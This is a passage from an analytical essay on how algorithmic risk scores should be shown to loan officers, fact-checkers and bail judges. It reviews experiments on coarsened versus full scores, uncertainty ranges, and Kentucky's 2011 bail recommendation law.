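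There is some evidence that experts make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists did not allow for the overlap between their own information and an AI's predictions, according to the abstract of their working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong hypothesise that people make a different mistake, giving an algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they know something useful that it lacks. An officer who did this would lose much of the benefit of seeing the score.

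#### Not knowing how good the score is

Even someone who reasons perfectly may not know how accurate the algorithm is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when such a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's prediction. A gain is guaranteed if the prediction has at least some minimum correlation with the truth and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the human's. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate human.

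Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of language models and found that their errors were positively correlated, which is the harder case. Risk scores are a different kind of prediction, but a county that has just adopted the PSA and has no local data faces the same uncertainty. A cautious judge there could ignore the score and lose nothing, but would gain nothing from it.

#### Checking less

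A loan officer who sees a score can still phone an employer or ask for payslips, and the score may affect whether they do. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a rational person who gets advice and then decides how much checking to do, given that checking takes effort. If only two outcomes matter, such as repayment and default, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision. The proof also implies that final decisions are on average at least as good with a score as with a recommendation made from it.

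Advice can do harm when there are three possible conditions. In one medical example, treatment helps severe patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. If an AI perfectly identifies the severe patients, investigating the others is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor treats none of them, including the low-risk patients who would have benefited. The average value of the decisions falls by about 18%, although the doctor is better off when the saved effort is included.

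This is not a reason to hide the score for repayment. The answer is less clear for cash bail, because Imai and colleagues' framework has four types of defendant, which the two-outcome case does not cover.

A final exception arises when the designer of an output and its user want different things. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example in which full information leaves the designer worse off than no information, because it leads the user to choose actions the designer dislikes.

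All this shows that a finer signal can do harm. Finding out how often it does requires experiments that compare scores with yes-or-no outputs.

### Does a score of 0.6137 mean anything?

But a score can also look more precise than it is. Suppose a lender estimates a borrower's chance of repayment from 400 similar past borrowers and gets 61.37%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 66%, so the last two digits mean nothing. The lender would need records of about 360 million similar borrowers to justify the fourth digit.

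This estimation error is separate from the uncertainty about what one borrower will do. A lender could know that exactly 61% of similar people repay and still not know whether this applicant will.

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show how large the error in a risk estimate can be in medicine. They built two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and one from 500. The model built from 500 patients put one patient's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

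Estimation error matters most near a threshold. Suppose a lender's estimate has a standard error of two percentage points and the threshold is 80%. An applicant estimated at 81% has roughly a 31% chance of truly being below the threshold, while for an applicant at 85% the chance is under 1%. A yes-or-no output hides this difference, and it gives opposite answers for applicants at 79.9% and 80.1%, even though the gap between them is meaningless. If a score looks more precise than it is, rounding it or showing a range is therefore better than replacing it with "approve" or "refuse".

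Sometimes error in a model's coefficients changes the best estimate of a person's risk. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk was at least 5%. The fitted formula gives 5.1%, but that figure is calculated as if the coefficients were exact. Averaging over the other plausible values gives 4.7%, so he should not have the biopsy.

### What a range adds

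If someone has to decide immediately, and the score is the best average estimate, the width of the uncertainty range around it should not change the decision. An applicant at 78% falls short of an 80% threshold whether the range is 77–79% or 60–92%. The range can help people decide whether to wait, gather more evidence or trust the model at all. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating how much of the uncertainty falls on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% might justify gathering more information before deciding.

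Ranges can also show whose predictions are least certain. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) points out that lenders have less data on historically disadvantaged groups, which makes predictions about them more uncertain. It suggests that a lender could randomly approve some applicants whose ranges overlap the threshold, to learn whether people it normally refuses would repay.

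The officer's own knowledge can still matter when the range is narrow, because the range describes how well the model has estimated the risk for people with the same recorded facts. If applicant A's score were 70% with a range of 69–71%, the new job would still raise the chance to 82%.

A range can also miss errors in the model's design. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of heart disease in English primary care, varied choices such as which patient facts to include and whether to allow for the trend in heart disease over time. Scaled up to England, the results implied that 3.8 million patients could be wrongly classified as needing statins depending on the model, mostly because of how it handled the time trend. The usual measures of overall performance did not detect the problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which covers consumer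 credit and reoffending, similarly warns that a flag on an uncertain prediction conveys the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, not whether the prediction is right.

Some ways of displaying uncertainty have much the same problem as a yes-or-no output. Conformal prediction, a popular method, produces a set of outcomes that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For a loan, that set would normally be "repay", "default" or both, so the officer learns little about how far the applicant's score is from an 80% threshold. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, find it unclear how much such sets help people decide, because the guaranteed rate has no clear connection to the decision-maker's goals.

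Riley and colleagues want model builders to calculate ranges but do not want doctors to show them to every patient, because a single probability is already hard to explain and a range may cause confusion or anxiety. This objection seems weaker for judges and loan officers, who are professionals and use scores repeatedly.

#### Evidence from college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) used a field experiment in college admissions to test whether arbitrary differences between models affect expert decisions. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that predicted admission to a selective US university. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. They did not see a range or the other model's score.

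The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would still have raised their chance by about a quarter.

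Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers mostly ignored the scores or sensibly discounted small differences between them. The university also presented the score as a rough guide, with no threshold or recommendation attached. The result offers some reassurance that experts don't automatically follow noise in a score, but it doesn't show what a judge would do if the same noise changed a tool's output from "release" to "detain".

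## Choosing what to show the judge or loan officer

Once officials or lenders have a score and a threshold, they have to decide how much to show the judge or loan officer. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repayment, and the algorithm estimates an applicant's chance at 58%. The lender has five main options.

| Option | What the loan officer gets | Where something similar exists |
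|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The application alone | Bail decisions without a risk tool |
| Score | "58%" | The PSA's six levels |
| Band | "Moderate" | Kentucky before June 2011 |
| Recommendation | "Approve" | Desktop Underwriter |
| Selective automation | Only the cases the algorithm doesn't settle alone | Many online credit card applications |

Blackwell showed that a person who reasoned correctly would never do worse with the score than with a band or recommendation made from it. The main reason to show less is therefore that people make mistakes. Two experiments measured how people use these displays, with different results. Loan specialists decided better when they saw less, but fact-checkers did not.

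### An experiment with 149 loan specialists

In October and early November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, who had worked in the field for an average of 12 years. Each practised on 10 real loan applications and then approved or refused 50 more. For each one, they saw the size of the loan and its repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores.

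The applications came from Home Credit, a lender that had already granted the loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. Specialists earned 10 cents for every correct decision, whether they approved someone who repaid or refused someone who didn't. Because either mistake meant missing the same 10 cents, the right threshold was a 50% chance of repayment.

The researchers also trained an AI model on Home Credit's records to estimate that chance. Each specialist worked under five conditions in random order, with ten applications in each. In three of the conditions, the specialist saw only whether the AI's score was above or below a threshold.

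| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The full score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and the specialists on their own did barely better. Following the AI whenever its score was above 50 would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best display, the specialists were eight percentage points less accurate than that.

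The four-point advantage of "above 50" over the full score has a wide margin of error, from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces it to 2.9 points, with a range that only just excludes zero. The researchers had planned for 300 participants but halved the target before they started, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2024), where economists register their experiments in advance. However, they had predicted in their registered plan that the threshold of 50 would do best. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than four points.

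Specialists also took about three seconds less per application with "above 50" than with the full score, or 7% of their time.

### Why less information helped

In this experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. The AI had used everything in the application and more, and among applicants with the same AI score, a specialist's own estimate did not help predict who would repay. The specialists' best strategy was to approve everyone with a score above 50 and ignore their own estimates.

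The specialists relied heavily on their own judgment. When the researchers asked them for a probability of repayment, most approved applicants they rated above 50% and refused those below. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from how they estimated the probability, not from using the wrong threshold.

Suppose a specialist averages the AI's score with their own estimate. They think each of three applications has a 40% chance of repayment. The AI's scores are 56%, 88% and 96%, which average 80%.

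| AI score | Belief with the full score | Decision | Belief with "above 50" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 48% | Refuse | 60% | Approve |
| 88% | 64% | Approve | 60% | Approve |
| 96% | 68% | Approve | 60% | Approve |

If the specialist sees a score of 56%, it isn't high enough to overcome their doubts, and they refuse an applicant who will probably repay. If they see only "above 50", they know just that the applicant belongs to a group with an average of 80%, so they approve. They would approve the other two applicants whether they saw the exact scores or only "above 50".

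Dreyfuss and Hoong describe this using "disagreement regions", the combinations of AI score and human reading where a biased person and a perfect reasoner would decide differently. A well-placed threshold groups those cases with neighbouring ones where the two would agree. The same happens below the threshold, where a score of 44% looks more worrying if the specialist sees only "below 50".

Pooling can also backfire. If the specialist's own reading were 10%, the full scores would give beliefs of 33%, 49% and 53%, and the specialist would approve the third applicant. If the message were only "above 50", the specialist would have a belief of 45% for all three and refuse them all. In the experiment, specialists mostly followed the message when their own reading was between about 40% and 90%, and relied on their own reading outside that range. The gains from pooling outweighed the losses, mainly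 because specialists approved more applicants who went on to repay.

This also explains why the other thresholds failed. With a threshold of 70, applicants at 10% and 60% both get "below 70", and with a threshold of 30, applicants at 40% and 95% both get "above 30". The specialists treated "above 70" as a stronger endorsement than "above 30", but they couldn't recover the information the message left out.

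#### Which mistake were they making?

At least three different mistakes could produce this pattern. Specialists might trust the AI too little (automation neglect), be overconfident in their own reading, or count the same facts twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's score (correlation neglect). Dreyfuss and Hoong simulated a human and an AI whose signals had a correlation of 0.8. When the simulated human assumed no correlation, they gave their own reading too much weight, much as the real specialists did.

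The opposite mistake, automation bias, is giving the AI too much weight. It could do no harm here because following the AI completely was the best strategy.

Specialists who tended to underweight information from algorithms, as measured in a separate test, gained more from AI help. Another test, for correlation neglect, did not predict who gained. These results are suggestive at best, because they come from splitting 149 people into halves. Dreyfuss and Hoong see an advantage in coarsening because it can work without anyone knowing which bias is responsible.

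### Why the best threshold is close to the AI's own

If the researchers had raised the threshold from 50 to 55, the message for applicants scoring between 50 and 55 would have changed from "above" to "below". Specialists who followed the message would have refused these applicants, even though each was more likely than not to repay, so accuracy would have fallen.

Moving the threshold also changes who follows the message. Raising it from 50 to 55 makes "above the threshold" slightly stronger evidence for approval, so it might persuade a few specialists who would otherwise have refused. It also makes "below the threshold" a weaker warning, which a few others might start to ignore. Unless many specialists are close to changing their minds, these effects are small, and the best threshold is close to the point where approving the marginal applicant brings neither a gain nor a loss on average.

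When the human's reading adds no information beyond the score, that point depends only on how bad each of the two mistakes is. It then equals the threshold the AI would use if it decided alone, which was 50% in the experiment.

If the human does know something useful, the AI's own threshold is still roughly right as long as the cases where people follow the message are typical. If they aren't, it could be much too high or too low. For example, if loan officers mostly followed the message on applications with problems the AI had missed, the threshold should be higher.

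#### A different threshold for each person

A single threshold for everybody does not account for large differences between specialists. The "above 50" threshold raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points compared with no AI, but women's by only 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well without AI. Less experienced specialists did worse without AI but gained more from it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to predict which threshold would suit that specialist best. They would have kept 55% of specialists at a threshold of 50, moved 30% to 70 and moved 15% to 30, for a predicted average gain of 2.5 points. But they based these predictions on a small sample of ten decisions per person in each condition.

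To test the idea, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, with 200 to 300 loan specialists, half of whom would get personal thresholds. It was due to end in June 2025, but the registration lists no results. MIT Sloan's *Ruru Hoong* lists a newer version of the original paper, dated September 2025. The summary on Dreyfuss's website reports only the first experiment, so the 2.5 points are still a prediction.

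Letting specialists choose what they see may not work either. At the end of the first experiment, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes-or-no message and 35 chose no AI. When asked for their ideal threshold, many picked one above 50, perhaps because lenders train them to look for applicants who are clearly good.

### An experiment with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a different conclusion about showing the full score. They asked 1,501 people from Prolific, an online panel, to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. Each participant judged 30 statements and saw an estimate of the probability that each was true from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Participants could also search the web, which the AI could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a better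 chance in a lottery if their own probability estimates were accurate.

The researchers used the answers to estimate $V(x)$, the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of $x$.

| AI probability shown ($x$) | People correct, $V(x)$ | Correct if they had just followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

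People's judgment helped a lot when the AI's prediction was uncertain. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow its prediction.

#### What the shape of V means

The values of $V(x)$ are high at both ends and low in the middle, and the curve is approximately convex. For a convex curve, the value at the average of two points is never higher than the average of the two values:

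$$V\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{V(x_1)+V(x_2)}{2}.$$

Suppose half of the statements have an AI probability of 24% and half have 81%. If people see these numbers, they will be right about 76% of the time, the average of 73% and 79%. If the designer hides which is which, people know only the average probability, 52.5%, and their accuracy drops to about 63%. If $V$ is convex, pooling cases never helps, so the best policy is to show the full score. Iqbal and Rainforth found the same condition with the sign reversed, because they measured losses instead of accuracy.

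If the curve bulged upward somewhere, pooling the cases on either side of the bulge would help. Such a bulge could appear if a precise score made people stop checking. The fact-checkers did check less when the AI's probability was extreme, spending about 40% less time on a statement at 100% than on one at 50%. But this affected their accuracy too little to change the conclusion.

The researchers can use $V$ to predict how well other displays would work without testing each one. They checked the predictions on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each of five designs.

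| Design | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68.9% |
| One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| Full score | 72.3% |
| Automate clear cases, show no AI on the rest | 74.7% |
| Automate clear cases, show the full score on the rest | 74.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than expected, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be a little easier for humans.

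#### Three signals instead of a hundred

The traffic-light design divided the AI's probabilities at 40% and 68%. It did as well as the full score because $V$ is close to three straight lines joined together, and pooling cases along a straight line doesn't reduce performance.

This result supports using a simple display, but the one people saw gave the average for the group (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than colours or words such as "uncertain". A county that wants the same benefit should probably print the success rate beside each level, as Boone County's matrix does, and not just call a defendant "moderate risk".

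#### Automating the clear cases

Under the best design, the AI alone decided the statements with a probability below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest, a little under half. Their judgments made this design 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases made almost no difference (74.9% against 74.7%). The AI's confidence was low on all of these cases, so its probabilities carried little information. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and very little from having both work on the same case.

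Anyone who automates part of a caseload should tell the people deciding the rest what kind of cases remain. Suppose a court automatically released everyone below a certain risk. The remaining defendants would be riskier on average, and a judge who didn't know this might misjudge them. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed a similar policy in which the AI could settle only statements it classified as true. They predicted that people would get 65.3% of the remaining statements right if they adjusted to the new mix and 61.2% if they didn't.

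#### Too much faith in oneself, or too little in the AI?

The fact-checkers gave the AI's probability too little weight relative to their own judgement, much as the loan specialists had. Agarwal and colleagues went further and separated the two possible causes. Let $x$ be the AI's probability, $s$ the person's own and $p$ the one they settle on. A simple version of the model is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{b}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{c}.$$

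If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources don't overlap, the correct weights are $b = 1$ and $c = 1$. A person with $b$ below 1 underweights the AI, and a person with $c$ above 1 is overconfident in their own information. The last column shows what happens when the AI gives 80% and the person's own information points to 30%.

| | $b$ (AI) | $c$ (own) | Combined probability |
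|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 41% |

The radiologists come from the earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. With either group's weights, a person ends up on the wrong side of 50%, for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly the right weight and their own information far too much. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. The radiologists gave their own information about the right weight and the AI too little.

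Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, amateurs might benefit most from feedback on their own accuracy, while professionals might benefit most from evidence of the tool's accuracy.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most convincing explanation is that only the fact-checkers had useful information the AI lacked. The loan specialists had none, so every justified decision agreed with the AI, and a display that made them agree more often was bound to help. The fact-checkers could look things up, and they beat the AI by a wide margin on uncertain statements. They needed to know how sure the AI was to decide when to rely on their own research.

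Agarwal and colleagues have a result that supports this. They also asked which display would be best if the designer only wanted people to agree with the AI. Using the same fact-checkers' answers, they found that the best display was a two-way split at just over 50%, almost exactly what worked for the loan specialists. (Agreement and accuracy are still not the same, even for someone with no private information. Agreeing with a score of 90% instead of going against it raises the chance of being right from 10% to 90%, but with a score of 51% it only raises it from 49% to 51%.)

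*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives general conditions under which coarsening can fully correct a biased person's decisions. The categories must be "safe", meaning that the person acts correctly on each of them despite the bias, and "lossless", meaning that they keep the full value of the original information. In the loan experiment, "above 50" and "below 50" were lossless because only the side of the threshold mattered, but they weren't entirely safe, since specialists still overrode them. A two-way split is usually not lossless for someone with private information, because the right decision can depend on how far the score is from the threshold.

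The two papers also make different assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues assume that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the designer produced it. This is false when the human and the AI rely on the same facts. Suppose they always reach the same probability. If the AI shows 50%, the human also thinks 50% and will be right half the time. Now suppose the AI's probability is either 0% or 100%, with equal chances, and the human is told only that. The average is still 50%, but the human already knows which one it is and will always be right.

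The fact-checkers' judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's, so the assumption worked well enough for them. The assumption would not be safe for the loan specialists, who were reading some of the same facts as the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume instead that a higher score never makes anyone less likely to approve, which seems reasonable in both settings.

The participants also differed, with professionals in one experiment and ordinary members of an online panel in the other. Neither experiment shows how much this mattered. Agarwal and colleagues never tested a two-way split on their fact-checkers, so their case against it rests on the shape of $V$. Finding out which difference was decisive would require giving loan specialists useful private information and repeating the comparison. Dreyfuss and Hoong said in July 2025 that they were running such an experiment.

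Real loan officers may have more to contribute than the ones in the experiment. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that let AI make its decisions alone from 2021. The lender brought loan officers back in 2023, partly to reach clients about whom facts outside the data may matter more.

### What neither experiment shows about judges

Neither experiment included judges, and a bail decision differs from both tasks in ways that could change the result. Judges often have some private information, such as the police statements that Utah's judges read. This makes them more like the fact-checkers, which is a reason to show them the score, but nobody has measured $V$ for judges.

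Both experiments counted correct decisions, which was possible because the researchers knew whether every statement was true and whether every borrower had repaid. Selective labels make it difficult to count how often a judge was right about bail.

The participants also had no reason to prefer one mistake over the other. A judge who expects more blame for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly detaining one might detain a defendant despite believing a low risk score, and a display that corrects the judge's beliefs about risk would not change that.

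Finally, neither experiment tested a recommendation in the strict sense. The loan specialists saw a message such as "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50", which is close to advice but doesn't name an action. The fact-checkers always saw a probability, because the researchers wanted to avoid wording effects. A judge who sees "release" also gets an official view of what to do, and perhaps some protection from blame if the decision goes wrong.

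### When accuracy comes from compliance

The loan specialists became more accurate because they went against the AI less often. They kept the final say, and nobody deceived them, since they knew the threshold and could read how the AI worked. But the designer chose the display that would bring their decisions closest to the AI's. This is steering, which means changing a decision through what people see while leaving it to them.

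Accuracy alone doesn't show the downsides of such a change. Suppose an algorithm's recommendation is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a lender tries two displays.

| | Full score | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 100 |
| Overrides that were right | 60 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 720 | 740 |
| Algorithm's errors caught | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

Showing the recommendation leads to better decisions overall, but people catch only a third as many of the algorithm's errors as they do with the full score. A lender that keeps loan officers to improve average accuracy should therefore show them the recommendation. The full score may be better, despite the lower accuracy, if the loan officers are there as a safeguard against serious algorithm failures, such as after a recession changes who repays.

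Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that lenders keep humans in the process partly because of legal liability and the need to explain decisions. Those reasons apply even if the human rarely disagrees with the AI. But if officials want a judge to consider each defendant independently, a display designed to produce agreement works against that aim. Selective automation is at least more transparent, because everyone can see which cases a human decided.

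Choosing what to show people becomes harder as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. People who saw its full score and had the final say would be right 83.0% of the time, if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The best mix of automation and human judgement would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of cases. In this task, letting a human decide every case would therefore be nearly four percentage points less accurate than the best mix. A display that encouraged people to agree with the AI could recover some of that accuracy, but only by making their final say matter less.

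## How a recommendation moves judges when the score stays the same

Kentucky's 2011 bail law makes it possible to test the effect of a recommendation separately from the score, which the loan and fact-checking experiments did not do. Starting June 8, 2011, the law added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk of missing court or being rearrested, without changing the risk bands that judges could already hear. Trials that show some judges the whole PSA report and others nothing can't isolate the recommendation's effect, because the judges who see the recommendation also see the scores.

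Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't afford bail can't pay a company to post it for them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man whose bail was set at $7,500 by a Kentucky judge in 2018. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The law called for a considerable change in judges' habits. It recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who made up about 90% of cases, but judges had been deciding against money bail in less than a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points on the state's 24-point checklist, while the legislature's covered everyone with fewer than 14.

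### Low and moderate risk against high risk

Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, when the scoring rules did not change. The court records contained only the bands, so Albright reconstructed each defendant's points from the facts used to score them. Albright left out the many misdemeanors for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that change could have altered the mix of people who came before judges.

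High-risk defendants got no recommendation either before or after the law. If something else had made judges more lenient in June 2011, it should have affected these cases too, but judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% from the earlier share of 31%.

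The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points for defendants who scored 0, from a starting rate of 60%, and 10.1 percentage points for those who scored 13, from a starting rate of 18%. The proportional rise was therefore much larger for defendants who scored 13.

This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check that, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March. The groups did move together in those months, and adjusting for charges, judges and counties barely changes the result.

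### The jump between 13 and 14 points

Albright's other method uses only defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation against money bail only for the person with 13. Defendants just below the boundary were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it.

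The recommendation did not cause all of that jump. Judges also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rises from about 40% to 60% across the boundary. But both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the jump before the law from the jump after it.

| Extra chance of avoiding money bail just below the boundary | Before the law | After the law | Change |
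|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate–high (13 against 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low–moderate (5 against 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a rise of about 40%.

#### Judges who had ignored the bands

Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had started to use the risk bands, rather than from the recommendation. Before the law, judges and pretrial officers could leave the risk band out of their phone call, but afterwards judges had to consider it.

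The boundary between low and moderate risk helps separate the two, because defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation and only the band differed. If every judge had already been using the bands, the jump at this boundary should have been the same before and after the law. It rose from 7.9 points to 9.9, which suggests that judges were using the bands in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

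Let $R$ be the effect of the recommendation and $L$ the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. The law brought the bands into the remaining 20% of cases, so

$$R + 0.2L = 6.2.$$

If the bands caused all of the earlier 6.5-point jump, $L$ would be 6.5/0.8, or 8.1, so it can't be larger than that. The recommendation alone therefore raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 30% to 40%, for defendants near the boundary.

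That range is less certain than it looks because it treats the measured jumps as exact, although the estimates from before the law are noisy. It also assumes that judges who began to use the bands reacted to them the same way as judges who already used them.

#### Defendants with no risk factors

Albright also did a simpler check, without this algebra, using people arrested for misdemeanors who scored 0 points, about 7% of cases. They had no convictions, missed court dates or other pending charges. A judge would learn this within moments of starting the call, so hearing "low risk" would add no information.

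The share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This seems to be the study's most convincing result, since it is hard to think of anything judges could have learned from the algorithm about these defendants.

### Did the effect last?

Albright's data end in June 2013, but Megan Stevenson, a law professor who had studied the same reform earlier, followed it for longer. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson described judges as "going back to their prior ways".

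The two studies measure slightly different things. Stevenson estimated the effect of the whole reform, including the new duty to consider the bands. Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, so judges in the later years heard results from a different tool. Still, the decline is a reason to doubt that a recommendation changes judges' behavior permanently. A county that measured the effect only in the first year might overestimate the lasting effect by half or more.

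Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention after allowing for different trends between regions. But a 2019 study reported by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges overrode moderate-risk results more often when the defendant was Black. Slides for an earlier version of Albright's paper show the same pattern among Black and white defendants with the same risk, though the April 2025 version leaves it out. These findings are compatible because a reform can make judges more lenient towards everyone and leave an existing gap in place.

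### Changed beliefs or changed blame

Albright considers two explanations for the Kentucky results. The first is that a recommendation affects judges only by giving them information about the defendant's risk. If so, a judge who already knew the band should not have changed their decisions, because the recommendation depended entirely on the band and added no new information.

The other is that the recommendation makes mistakes less costly to the judge. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

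$$P_m B > P_d J,$$

where $P_m$ is the chance of misconduct without money bail and $B$ is the blame the judge would get for it. $P_d$ is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and $J$ is what that detention costs the judge.

Suppose $P_d$ is 50%, $J$ is 2 and $B$ is 10. The judge sets money bail for anyone with a risk above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame $B$ to 5 because the judge can point to the law, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge will now release a defendant with a 15% risk, even though their estimate of that risk hasn't changed.

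This explanation predicts more leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, which is what happened. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may pass to the legislature. Albright also cites anecdotal support from a report that judges in New York routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to.

But nobody observed blame directly in Kentucky, and other explanations fit the same numbers:

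- Overriding the recommendation took a little effort, since judges had to give a reason.
- Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them.
- Judges heard "moderate" without a percentage. Some may have concluded from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had assumed, which would be a change in beliefs after all.

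The last of these can't easily explain the results for people with no risk factors, but the first two can. In the summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright uses the broader phrase "cost of certain decisions", which covers effort as well as blame. The evidence for that broader claim is strong. Blame is a plausible reason for the change in cost, but the study can't show that it is the main one.

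### When going against advice makes a mistake worse

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the same idea more generally. A judge with private information receives a recommendation and makes the final decision. The judge and the tool's designer agree about how bad each kind of mistake is, except that a mistake is worse for the judge if it went against the recommendation.

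In the notation used earlier for setting thresholds, $D$ is the cost of a needless detention and $M$ the cost of misconduct. Let $\Delta_M$ be the extra cost to the judge if someone commits misconduct after the judge ignored "detain". The judge then releases people only if their risk is at most

$$\frac{D}{D + M + \Delta_M}.$$

Albright's explanation works in the other direction. A judge who follows a "release" recommendation takes less of the blame for any misconduct, which lowers $M$. The table shows both effects for a judge who considers misconduct four times as bad as a needless detention.

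| What the judge hears | Cost of misconduct to the judge | Judge detains above |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 4 | 20% |
| "Detain", with extra blame for ignoring it | 8 | 11% |
| "Release", with cover for following it | 2 | 33% |

The idea that a recommendation gives judges cover when they follow it fits Kentucky better than the idea that it brings them extra blame when they override it. Kentucky judges could override the recommendation only by being stricter, and as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, a judge who wrongly jails someone may face no scrutiny. Extra blame for going against advice should therefore matter most when the advice is to detain.

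McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, can have the same effect as an extra penalty from other people. A judge who compares each result with what would have happened had they followed the tool will regret a bad override more than they enjoy a good one.

#### How much harm this does

When anything makes judges follow the tool more than they otherwise would, they use less of what they know. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can therefore be worse than none.

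For example, suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 defendants, using only facts the judge already has, so the recommendation gives the judge no new information. The judge correctly thinks that 50 of them have a 15% risk of misconduct and the other 50 have a 40% risk. With a threshold of 20%, the judge would release the first 50, and an average of 7.5 of them would commit misconduct. At four units of harm each, that is 30 units. If fear of blame lowers the threshold to 11%, the judge detains these 50 people too. That leads to an average of 42.5 needless detentions, or 42.5 units of harm at one unit each.

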